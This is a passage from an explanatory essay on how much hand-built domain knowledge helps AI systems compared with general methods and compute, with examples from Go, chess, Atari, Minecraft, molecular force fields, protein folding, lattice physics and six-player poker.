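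AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules, a scoring method and a network shaped like the board, and showed it every position in all eight rotations and reflections. The lack of human instruction was noticeable in how late in its training it learned ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn.

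### Removing the symmetries and the rules

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Because the rules of chess and shogi are not symmetric, its designers stopped using the eight board symmetries that AlphaGo Zero had used to produce extra training data. They also stopped tuning the search settings for each game, and varied only the learning schedule and the amount of random exploration. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that AlphaZero won 61 percent of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. They conclude that a general approach can match the performance of one that used symmetry to produce eight times as much data. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a program can be both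 general and strong.

The theory of symmetry suggests that AlphaZero should have needed more data to achieve this, and it did get more. Both programs trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used 4,096 positions per step instead of 2,048. In an earlier account of the work, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go with 800 simulated paths per move, whereas AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million with 1,600. If the games were equally long, AlphaZero did a little over twice as much searching. It won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero. The run in the final paper took 13 days instead of 34 hours, with the same 5,000 TPUs generating games, and did hardly better against that opponent. Because the runs differed so much and the training also changed in other ways, nobody can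 say exactly how much the symmetries helped.

In chess, AlphaZero used a general learning method against Stockfish, a program built on decades of specialised work. Stockfish evaluated positions using hand-made features such as pawn structure and king safety, and used many chess-specific rules to choose which moves to skip in its search. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of about 57 percent, or an advantage of roughly 50 Elo points. AlphaZero evaluated positions much more slowly and selectively, examining 60,000 per second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

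The programs also ran on different hardware. Both had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, which Stockfish can't use. In a first match of 100 games, each side had one minute per move and Stockfish had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that people criticised these conditions and that AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage. The later match used tournament-style time limits and gave Stockfish the processor setup from a computer chess championship. AlphaZero also won when it had a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. These results answer most of the complaints about time limits, but the hardware is still hard to compare because no set number of ordinary cores is equivalent to a TPU.

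AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), used a learned model for all of this instead. One network turns the board into a list of numbers, a second updates the list for an imagined move, and a third uses the list to predict good moves and the likely result. The numbers need not describe an actual board. Training runs the model five moves ahead along real games and corrects its predictions.

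MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go, even though its network used 16 blocks of layers per evaluation instead of 20, and matched it in chess and shogi. The learned model also stayed accurate when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. MuZero was also considerably more general, since the same algorithm set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where the program is not given the rules. It used 20 billion frames of play, compared with 37.5 billion for the previous best method.

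The environment still gave MuZero a lot of information. During self-play, a simulator programmed with the rules carried out every real move, reported the winner and listed the legal moves in the current position. MuZero therefore shows that a program can learn rules from unlimited correct examples, but a robot or a laboratory rarely has so many. Planning helped less in Atari, where performance stopped improving after about 100 simulated paths, probably because the learned model was less accurate there.

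### KataGo puts knowledge back

The DeepMind series shows that a Go program can reach superhuman strength without much specialised knowledge, but not how much extra training this requires. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) took an AlphaZero-style program, which still started from random play and used no human games, and added improvements to make it learn faster. Some would work in many games and others only in Go. He then removed each addition in turn, trained the program for about two days, and estimated how much longer it needed to reach the same strength.

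| Addition | Kind | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing deep and quick searches | general | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration, with its traces removed from the training targets | general | 1.25 times |
| Information from the whole board | general | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | general | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and final score | specific to Go | 1.65 times |
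| Go features and endgame shortcuts | specific to Go | 1.55 times |

The first addition resolves a conflict in AlphaZero's training. Learning to judge positions works best with many quick games, because each game provides only one result, but learning to choose moves requires deep searches. Wu's program, KataGo, searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the others, and it learned only from the deep searches. The second addition guaranteed a minimum amount of search for every randomly suggested move. The program then subtracted this minimum from the network's training target, unless the move had turned out to be good. The third gave the network averages and maxima over the whole board, because each convolutional layer combines information only from small neighbourhoods.

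Among the Go-specific additions, the larger gain came from predicting which player would own each point at the end, and by how much the winner would win. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, a map of the final territory shows where the mistake was, while the result alone does not. Wu suggests more generally that when an outcome is the sum of smaller events, a network should learn to predict those events too. Applying this to Go still requires a person to know how the game breaks down into parts. The input features included ladders, a pattern that AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn.

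Multiplying the separate speedups gives about 3.6 times faster learning from the four general additions, about 2.6 times from the two Go-specific ones, and 9.1 times from all six. This assumes that each addition helps equally whether or not the others are present, which Wu didn't test. He thinks 9.1 is too low because several effects were still growing when the two-day runs ended. The runs were also too short to show whether the advantage from Go knowledge stays constant or fades with scale, though the territory predictions were still helping when the program had reached roughly professional strength.

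The full program saved far more compute than that. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's public reproduction of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years to train. KataGo surpassed its strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about 50 times less. In a match with equal numbers of simulated paths, KataGo won 239 of 400 games. The measured additions account for a factor of 9 in the savings. Wu attributes some of the remaining factor of more than 5 to differences in infrastructure and implementation. If the factors are independent, KataGo without its Go-specific parts would still have needed about 20 times less compute than ELF, so better general methods and engineering saved much more than Go knowledge did.

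Wu also estimates that KataGo's training was at least ten times as efficient as that of Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero over several years. This estimate is rougher because some of Leela Zero's data were missing, bugs had slowed roughly the first tenth of its training, and it had received help from ELF's networks that was not counted. AlphaZero is even harder to compare. Wu counts about 41 TPU-years for its Go training, but 13 days on 5,000 TPUs would come to 178 TPU-years.

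Added compute later made KataGo stronger as well. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's newer networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times the 513 it needed to pass ELF. Contrary to Sutton's warning, the hand-built knowledge didn't stop KataGo from using more compute, perhaps because it takes the form of extra inputs and training targets, which the network can ignore when they don't help. The same paper describes opponents that beat KataGo after being trained specifically to exploit it. An Elo rating measures results against a particular set of opponents, so an ablation based on ratings can miss weaknesses that none of them exploit.

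### Go-Explore and a map of the game

Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so even a program that plays at random soon gets something to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that a program acting at random may never score any. *Go-Explore* (2019) addresses this by saving each new kind of situation the program reaches, along with the way there. The program then returns to a promising one and explores from there with random actions, saving whatever it discovers. Once it has found high-scoring routes, a second stage trains a network to follow them reliably.

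People can add game knowledge by choosing which situations the program treats as different. The general version distinguishes them using a simplified picture of the screen, while another version uses domain knowledge: the character's position, room, level and keys. The version with domain knowledge explored more rooms with less experience, and its trained networks averaged 666,474 points, far above the general version. They also beat earlier programs that had learned from human demonstrations. The comparison is slightly unfair because a bug in the game hurt the general version more. That version had no information about the current level, so it couldn't work around the bug.

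In *First return, then explore* (2020), a few facts about one game took a later version of the program much further in that game, to an average of 1,731,645 points, 150 times the previous record. Without features designed for each game, the general method's exploration stage found routes with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games of a standard collection.

Critics object to the return step. An emulator can save and restore the exact state of a game, so the program can return to any remembered place at once. Earlier methods had to play from the start each time to get there, as would a robot in a real building. Scores that rely on restoring states are therefore hard to compare with those of programs that can't do so. A program can also learn to find its own way back, but the return journey then takes compute. The ability to reset the game is valuable help that doesn't appear in a list of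 the features that people supplied.

### Two routes to diamonds in Minecraft

Getting diamonds in the building game Minecraft poses the same difficulty over a longer period. A player must gather materials and make a series of tools before digging for diamonds, and random play almost never completes the sequence.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to play Minecraft from online videos of people playing it. Such videos are plentiful, but they don't record the player's key presses and mouse movements. The researchers therefore collected a small set of recordings that included these actions, and trained a model to infer them from the pictures. They used that model to label a huge collection of online videos, from which a second network learned to play. Further imitation and reinforcement learning then produced the first program that could make diamond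 tools, a task that can take a skilled human more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The researchers described hard tasks of this kind as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning.

A few months later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds from scratch. DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings from its own experience and practises inside that model, much as MuZero plans with a learned one. It used no human videos and kept the same settings for more than 150 tasks. This refutes the strongest form of the argument that a learner needs human examples before it can find any rewards, but it doesn't show that the examples are useless. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solved the diamond task only occasionally. Making diamond tools also takes more steps than collecting a diamond, so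 the two programs' training costs would be for different results.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the next version, Dreamer 4, which returned to learning from recordings and obtained diamonds without playing the real game during training. It learned most of its model of the game from videos without recorded actions, needed only a small amount of video with actions, and then practised inside the model. This result is more useful for robots and other systems that can't safely practise millions of times. The learning method is still general, but the recordings mean the program doesn't have to discover everything by trial and error. The model still has gaps, including a short memory and poor predictions of what the player is carrying.

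### Modern chess engines

Work on specialised chess engines continued after the victory of AlphaZero, a general method, because Stockfish's developers adopted part of its approach. They kept Stockfish's fast search, with its many hand-tuned rules, and added a small neural network to judge positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the resulting program the strongest chess engine. AlphaZero's closest successor is Leela Chess Zero, an open project that still learns by self-play. On an April 2026 rating list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had 3,652 points and Leela 3,444, which gives Stockfish an expected score of about 77 percent against Leela.

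The success of this mixture is surprising given what AlphaZero's designers wrote in 2017. They pointed out that earlier attempts to combine neural networks with Stockfish's kind of search had failed because the networks were too slow. They also argued that such a search, which follows the best line for each side, tends to pass the network's worst errors up to the final decision, whereas AlphaZero's search averages them out. Stockfish's network is fast enough because it is small and recalculates only what a move has changed. Both programs have been developed for years since 2018, and they are built for different hardware, so the gap in ratings does not reflect the value of the hand-tuned search alone. It does show that specialised search can remain useful for years after a general program has beaten it, provided that its developers replace the parts where learning does better.

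Researchers have also removed the search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) presents a DeepMind chess transformer with 270 million parameters that picks a move directly from the position. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish and Leela are rated on a different scale, so the numbers can't be compared. The transformer contains no chess-specific search, but it learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated, so its training data contain the results of a huge amount of specialised search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the transformer as a distillation of a search algorithm.

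A network can play this well without Stockfish as its teacher. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of Leela's networks, which learned through self-play and also reaches grandmaster level without looking ahead. But search produced the games it learned from. Both networks relied on search during training, though not during play, so neither shows that a program can learn grandmaster-level chess with no search at any stage.

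## Experiments that add or remove scientific knowledge

Examples are usually harder to obtain for scientific problems than for games, because each new one requires a laboratory measurement or a long calculation. Researchers have tested the value of built-in scientific knowledge most carefully with the symmetries of space, because they can state these exactly and leave them out of a network without changing the task.

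### A molecule and its rotated copies

Suppose a network predicts the energy of a molecule and the force on each of its atoms. If the molecule turns by 90 degrees, its energy stays the same and the forces turn with it. The predictions of an equivariant network, which has a built-in rotation constraint, follow this rule at every angle even before training, because its layers combine directions only in ways that turn with the input. An ordinary network receives the atoms' coordinates as plain numbers, which change when the molecule turns, so it has to learn that both sets of numbers describe the same molecule. Developers usually teach it this through data augmentation, rotating each training example at random and rotating the correct forces to match.

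Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many rotated copies this takes. They assume that the energy can change noticeably once an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström, roughly a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. A neighbour 4 ångströms away can sit anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4², or about 200 square ångströms. Dividing that area into patches of 0.1 by 0.1 ångström gives about 20,000 patches, so about 20,000 rotated copies would cover the possible orientations. A large data set also already contains similar groups of atoms at many angles.

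Other symmetries are much harder to learn this way. Thirty neighbouring atoms can be listed in about 10^32 orders, and covering every position of a molecule in open space would take infinitely many copies. Almost all current models of atomic forces therefore build in the symmetries of order and position, including most of those that researchers call unconstrained.

### Equal compute with and without the constraint

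Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, measured how building symmetry into a network affects the compute it needs. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and trained networks to predict the objects' next positions from two earlier moments. One network was a standard transformer, and the other had a similar layout but represented positions and directions so that rotating, shifting or reflecting a scene would transform its predictions in the same way. The training budgets ran from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, and at each budget they tried several ways of dividing the compute between a larger model and longer training.

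They then fitted the error *L* to the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*, where each token is one triangular face of an object's surface:

standard: *L* = 1.27/*N*^0.909 + 0.202/*D*^0.379

equivariant: *L* = 0.000282/*N*^0.348 + 469/*D*^0.734

With the best division of a total budget *C*, the formulas become

standard: *L* = 1.03/*C*^0.268

equivariant: *L* = 0.14/*C*^0.236

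Over the tested range, the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard transformer at any given compute budget. With a scaling exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its error. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the results are consistent with a constant advantage. Extrapolating from the central values would make the curves cross near 10^27 operations, but that is 100 million times the largest budget tested, and a small error in either exponent would move the crossing by many orders of magnitude or remove it.

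In another experiment, they fixed the budget at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. When examples were scarce, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant network, but adding randomly rotated and shifted copies closed the gap. When examples were plentiful enough that the network saw each one only once, the copies made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Augmentation could make up for missing data, but the standard transformer still needed extra compute to match the equivariant network.

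The 13-fold figure is based on a theoretical count of operations. Two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, and the equivariant network used the processors less efficiently. Much of its advantage could therefore disappear on real hardware until someone writes faster software for it. Both networks also had other knowledge built in. The researchers forced each object to move as a rigid whole, which improved the results substantially, and made both networks ignore the order of the faces. Programs designed specifically for collisions perform better than either network.

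### Atomic forces and molecular transformers

Chemists calculate the forces between atoms with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics that is accurate but slow, and train networks to imitate the results. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* finds that encoding geometry in these networks gives an advantage that grows with compute. The study compared four kinds of network, trained on up to 34 million molecules. Error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.142 for a network without the rotation constraint, and 0.173, 0.255 and 0.403 for three networks that encode geometry in increasing detail. Halving the error takes about 130 times as much compute at the lowest exponent and less than 6 times as much at the highest. The pattern also held when compute was measured in processor time instead of operations.

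This difference is surprisingly large, because theory relates the exponent to the number of dimensions in the data, and rotation removes only three of the roughly 3*n* coordinates of a molecule with *n* atoms. The networks also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms they consider together in one step. The unconstrained network was a message-passing network, in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours, because standard transformers had been unstable in training. It got worse with more layers, while the equivariant networks improved, so it may have been a weak baseline that exaggerated the value of the constraint. More detailed geometric features also raised the exponent within a single design, eSEN. But every version of eSEN is equivariant, so this result shows the value of the features, not of the constraint.

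In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard billion-parameter transformer on raw atomic coordinates, without a list of which atoms are neighbours. They compared it with a 6-million-parameter version of eSEN, using the same four million training molecules and about 10^20 operations for each model. The transformer's energy error was 9 percent lower, at 118 against 130 thousandths of an electronvolt, but its force error was 41 percent higher. Most simulations depend mainly on forces, so the transformer had not fully matched eSEN.

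The transformer had nevertheless learned a good deal of physics. In its early layers, attention between atoms fell roughly as the inverse square of the distance and faded at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where chemists often set a cutoff by hand. When a molecule was rotated, the predicted forces also rotated with it almost exactly. However, Kreiman and colleagues had trained the model on rotated copies of molecules, so they had supplied this symmetry through the data.

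For a system of 100 atoms, the transformer took 17 milliseconds and eSEN took 26, despite the difference in size. Current chips and software suit the large, regular matrix multiplications of a transformer better than the irregular steps of a network that follows lists of neighbours. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, a doctoral researcher in molecular design who blogs as chaitjo calls this kind of match a hardware lottery. The researcher expects diffusion-based generative models, which build structures by gradually removing noise, to give up equivariance in favour of scale.

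Bigi and colleagues report the strongest results for a network without the rotation constraint. On a standard set of small molecules, their model had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the training data, but each pass used less compute, so they estimate that total training compute was about the same. On a benchmark for discovering stable materials, a larger version with 730 million parameters matched the best equivariant models. These results make it less likely that the steep difference in exponents holds for every unconstrained design, although Bigi and colleagues did not measure exponents.

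Their network still builds in locality, the order of atoms and their position in space. Small errors in its learned symmetry can also have large effects. In one arrangement of titanium atoms, the forces balance exactly but the structure is unstable, like a pencil standing on its tip. An equivariant model leaves the atoms in place, but the unconstrained model's slight asymmetry pushed them into a different crystal structure. That may help a search for stable structures, but it can cause problems in software that assumes the original symmetry. Averaging the predictions over many rotations reduces such errors but uses more inference compute.

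Conservation of energy has been harder to leave out. A network can predict forces directly, or it can predict the energy and calculate the forces from its slope. The second method guarantees that energy is conserved, but direct prediction is two to three times as fast. When Kreiman and colleagues ran a simulation with a transformer that predicted forces directly, the total energy drifted until they retrained the model to calculate forces from the energy. Bigi and colleagues recommend direct prediction mainly for the early part of training, or alongside the slower method.

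Researchers can also put a symmetry into the training objective. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) presents a transformer trained with an extra objective that encourages its internal features to respect rotational symmetry. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry* tried a simpler version, penalising errors on five rotated copies of each molecule, and it did not help. The extra copies multiplied the compute per example by six and left the scaling exponent for compute unchanged.

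### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and predicting that shape from the sequence was an unsolved problem for decades. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached accuracy close to that of experiments for many proteins, using a design that drew heavily on biology and geometry. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network also keeps a record for every pair of amino acids and updates these records three amino acids at a time, because the distances among three points have to be consistent. A final module places the amino acids in space using calculations that don't depend on the protein's orientation.

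DeepMind's ablations of AlphaFold 2 showed that no single component was responsible for its success. Removing one component at a time usually reduced accuracy modestly. Removing both the rotation-respecting attention and recycling, in which the network feeds its prediction back in to refine it, reduced accuracy much more. The components could partly compensate for each other, so removing only one can underestimate how much they matter together.

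AlphaFold 3 (2024) uses less of this knowledge. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in an equivariant design and relied on data augmentation instead. The model generates a structure by starting with noise and gradually moving the atoms into place. But *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it kept the pair records and the triangle updates.

Apple's SimpleFold removes those too. It consists of standard transformer blocks and moves atoms step by step from random positions towards a folded structure. Instead of an alignment, it uses ESM2, a language model that other researchers had already trained on protein sequences. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall predicted shape matches the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. CASP14 is a set of 70 difficult proteins from a blind prediction contest, and CAMEO22 is an easier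 set of 183. AlphaFlow and ESMFlow are versions of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold that other researchers retrained to generate varied structures.

| Model | Evolutionary information | Pair records and triangle updates | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | alignment | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | alignment | yes | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | language model | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
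| ESMFlow | language model | yes | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | language model | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | language model | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but is well behind on the harder one. The missing triangle updates probably don't explain most of this gap, because ESMFold has them and scores slightly lower than SimpleFold on CASP14. The missing alignments are a more likely reason. The training objective may also matter, since AlphaFlow has all of AlphaFold 2's specialised components, but its score still fell by about 0.1 when researchers retrained it to generate varied structures. Each test protein has only one correct answer, which favours models that make a single best guess. SimpleFold did better on proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule, scoring 0.893 for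 covering both shapes, compared with 0.864 for AlphaFlow.

Removing the specialized parts greatly reduced the compute needed for each pass through the network. For a protein of 256 amino acids, AlphaFold 2 uses about 31 trillion operations per pass, while the largest SimpleFold uses 1.4 trillion despite having 30 times as many parameters. But SimpleFold takes 500 steps by default, for a total of roughly 690 trillion operations, while AlphaFold 2 uses about 124 trillion over four passes. On the same graphics processor, SimpleFold took 37 seconds and AlphaFold 2 took 8. For a protein of 1,024 amino acids, both took about 111 seconds, though SimpleFold takes only 45 seconds when run with 200 steps. The simpler network saves inference compute only for long proteins or short runs.

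Its training data came largely from specialised models. The largest version was trained on about 160,000 experimental structures, 270,000 AlphaFold predictions for well-studied proteins, and 8.6 million more predictions by AlphaFold and ESMFold. Experiments supplied less than 2 percent of the structures. Wang and colleagues kept only the earlier models' high-confidence predictions. AlphaFold 2 was also trained on some of its own predictions, but on a smaller scale.

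Versions of SimpleFold with 700 million parameters tended to be more accurate when their training data included more predicted structures in addition to the experimental ones. SimpleFold shows that a general network can learn from structures predicted by specialised models, but not that such a network could have solved the problem first, from experimental structures alone.

### Lattice field theory, where unconstrained networks fail

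Physicists who study the forces inside atomic nuclei replace continuous space and time with a grid, and place a matrix on each link between neighbouring points. They can choose an internal frame of reference separately at every point without changing any measurable result. This is called gauge symmetry. Augmentation can cover the rotations of a small group of atoms with 20,000 copies, but it has little chance of covering gauge symmetry. Even if each point had only two possible frames, a grid of 8 by 8 points would allow 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, combinations, and the real choices are continuous.

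*Lattice gauge equivariant convolutional neural networks* (Favoni, Ipp and colleagues, 2020) presents a network that builds gauge symmetry into every layer. In one test, the network predicts Wilson loops, which physicists calculate by multiplying the matrices around a closed path and adding up the diagonal of the result. The network learned gauge-invariant quantities that traditional convolutional networks were "incapable of finding". *Applications of Lattice Gauge Equivariant Neural Networks* (Favoni, Ipp and Müller, 2022) reports that such networks also work better on grids of different sizes. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (Favoni, 2025) also found that traditional networks predicted Wilson loops significantly worse.

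Kyle Cranmer had lattice field theory in mind when he called some problems nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning. In remarks that Nielsen quotes, he suggests that learning without the symmetry takes much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more, though he puts a question mark after "exponentially". The experiments support the claim that it takes more, but they don't establish how fast the requirement grows. They also test more than symmetry, because the designers built in the right operation as well. The special network's layers multiply short loops together to form longer ones, which is close to the definition of a Wilson loop. The 2020 comparison was with convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how a large modern transformer would do.

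### Image recognition

The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has far less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard dataset, but did better when it was first trained on about 300 million images.

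That result favored the more general design, but the older networks had not had the same resources. In 2023, DeepMind researchers trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, using about as much compute as large Vision Transformers. The best one reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as comparable transformers. At this scale, the built-in knowledge no longer gave an advantage, but it had not become the handicap that Sutton's argument would suggest.

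Convolution's guarantee is also less exact than its description implies. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how consistently networks respond when an image shifts or turns slightly. Steps between the convolutions distort fine detail and break the symmetry. The paper found that model size, the amount of data or the training procedure can affect learned symmetry more than architecture does. But all network types were less consistent on new images than on those they had trained on.

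### Why a general model catches up

These experiments suggest three reasons why a general model can reach the level of a specialised one, and they have different implications for cost.

In the collision experiment with plentiful data, both networks learned from the same kind of examples, and the standard transformer could match the other network's error by using roughly 13 times as many operations. Sutton describes this process of improving a general method with more compute.

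The Vision Transformer overtook convolutional networks of similar size when the training set was made hundreds of times larger. More training on the original images would not have had the same effect, because a network starts to memorise a small set of images if it sees them too often. A field can use this approach only if it can obtain enough examples.

**Knowledge moved from the models into the data.** A developer who trains a network on rotated molecules, instead of building in a symmetry constraint, still relies on knowing that physics is the same in every direction. SimpleFold gets most of its training structures from specialised programs and its evolutionary information from a separate language model. Even the least constrained models of atomic forces learn from energies and forces that chemists calculated with quantum theory. By Brooks's accounting, the total should include the resources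 used to produce such data.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one resource at a time. Brehmer and colleagues did this by holding compute fixed while varying the number of examples. The protein experiments can't fully separate the effect of more data from that of borrowed knowledge, because nearly all the extra structures came from earlier predictors. This distinction matters most for problems that no machine has solved, because they have no successful specialised model whose predictions could train a general one.

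## Cheap successes and retests of older techniques

Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em was an unsolved AI problem until 2019, when Pluribus became the first program to beat top professionals at it. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. It learned the game by playing against itself, using about $144 worth of processor time.

In hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player who bets only with strong hands soon becomes predictable, so good play has to include some bluffs. Programs for two-player poker aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee doesn't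 hold with six players. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals.

### Learning from regret

Pluribus trained with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The program plays a hand against copies of itself, then returns to each decision and uses the copies' strategies to calculate what the other actions would have earned. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the player's average result. The program adds up these regrets over many hands and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero.

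Suppose a player facing a bet begins by folding, calling and raising equally often. Compared with folding, calling would gain $40 and raising would lose $100, so the mixture loses $20 on average. By the second round the opponents have changed their play, and raising is now the best action.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in round 1 | $0 | $40 | −$100 |
| Total regret after round 1 | 20 | 60 | −80 |
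| Probability in round 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Value in round 2 | $0 | $20 | $55 |
| Total regret after round 2 | 5 | 65 | −40 |
| Probability in round 3 | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The player still never raises in round 3, because the bad result from round 1 counts against raising. If the values stay as they were in round 2, the probability of raising remains zero until round 5, when it becomes about a third. The full algorithm also weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the other players' choices lead to that decision. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies played over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

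Early mistakes can greatly slow this process. *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* gives the example of three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Choosing equally among them gives an average of −333,333, so the first two actions receive almost identical regrets. A common older variant takes 471,407 rounds to settle on the best action. Linear weighting takes 970, because it multiplies the regrets from round *t* by *t* so that early rounds soon stop mattering. Pluribus used a version of this for the first 400 minutes of training. The gain in real poker is much smaller, about a factor of three.

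### Simplifying the game and looking ahead

Even two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to store. Pluribus therefore trained on a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction. The rules allow bets of any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000, but the program considered only one to 14 raise sizes at each decision. It also grouped similar card combinations into buckets and played all the combinations in a bucket the same way. In the last betting round, about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations were grouped into 200 buckets, an average of 12 million per bucket. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, count 665 million betting sequences in the simplified game, of which training reached 414 million.

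The result is a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. Pluribus follows it for most of the first betting round, then computes a finer strategy for its current situation from the second round on. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and assign a fixed value to the position where it stops, but this fails when players hide information. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock seems harmless to a player who assumes the opponent will play each move equally often, but a real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

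Pluribus allows for such switches. Where the search stops, each remaining player can play the rest of the hand using the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which fold, call or raise more often. Because an unbalanced strategy does badly against opponents who can choose their reply, the search tends to find a balanced one. Before acting, the program also works out what it would do with every possible pair of private cards, which keeps its bets from revealing its actual pair. It needs the depth limit only in the first two rounds, since later rounds are usually short enough to search to the end.

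### The cost and the results

Pluribus used little compute for either training or play. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and used less than 512 gigabytes of memory. During matches, Pluribus ran on 28 cores without graphics processors. Against copies of itself, it took about 20 seconds per hand, roughly half the time professionals take.

The standard measure of success is the average win per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. The results below include a statistical correction that removes much of the effect of luck. The result for Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this format, comes from Facebook AI and is more recent than the final version of the scientific paper.

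| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's average win | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Darren Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

A win of 48 is large by professional standards, but the uncertainty is also large. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test and found a probability of 0.028 of a result this good if Pluribus were only breaking even. A two-sided 95 percent interval would just include zero. The result against Loeliger alone is consistent with him and Pluribus being equally strong. The evidence for Libratus, their earlier two-player program, is much firmer because it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands.

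The $144 also covers only the final training run, whereas Brooks's total cost includes the work that led up to it. Facebook AI notes that Pluribus incorporates large parts of the code that Sandholm's laboratory had developed over 16 years. *Pluribus*, gwern's online collection of reports about the program, quotes Elias as saying that an early version bluffed too often and had other weaknesses. The researchers modified and retrained it after he and others made suggestions, and he could then find no weaknesses. Brown says in the same collection that debugging was probably the hardest part, because luck makes it very slow to tell whether one version is better than another.

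### Why it took so little compute

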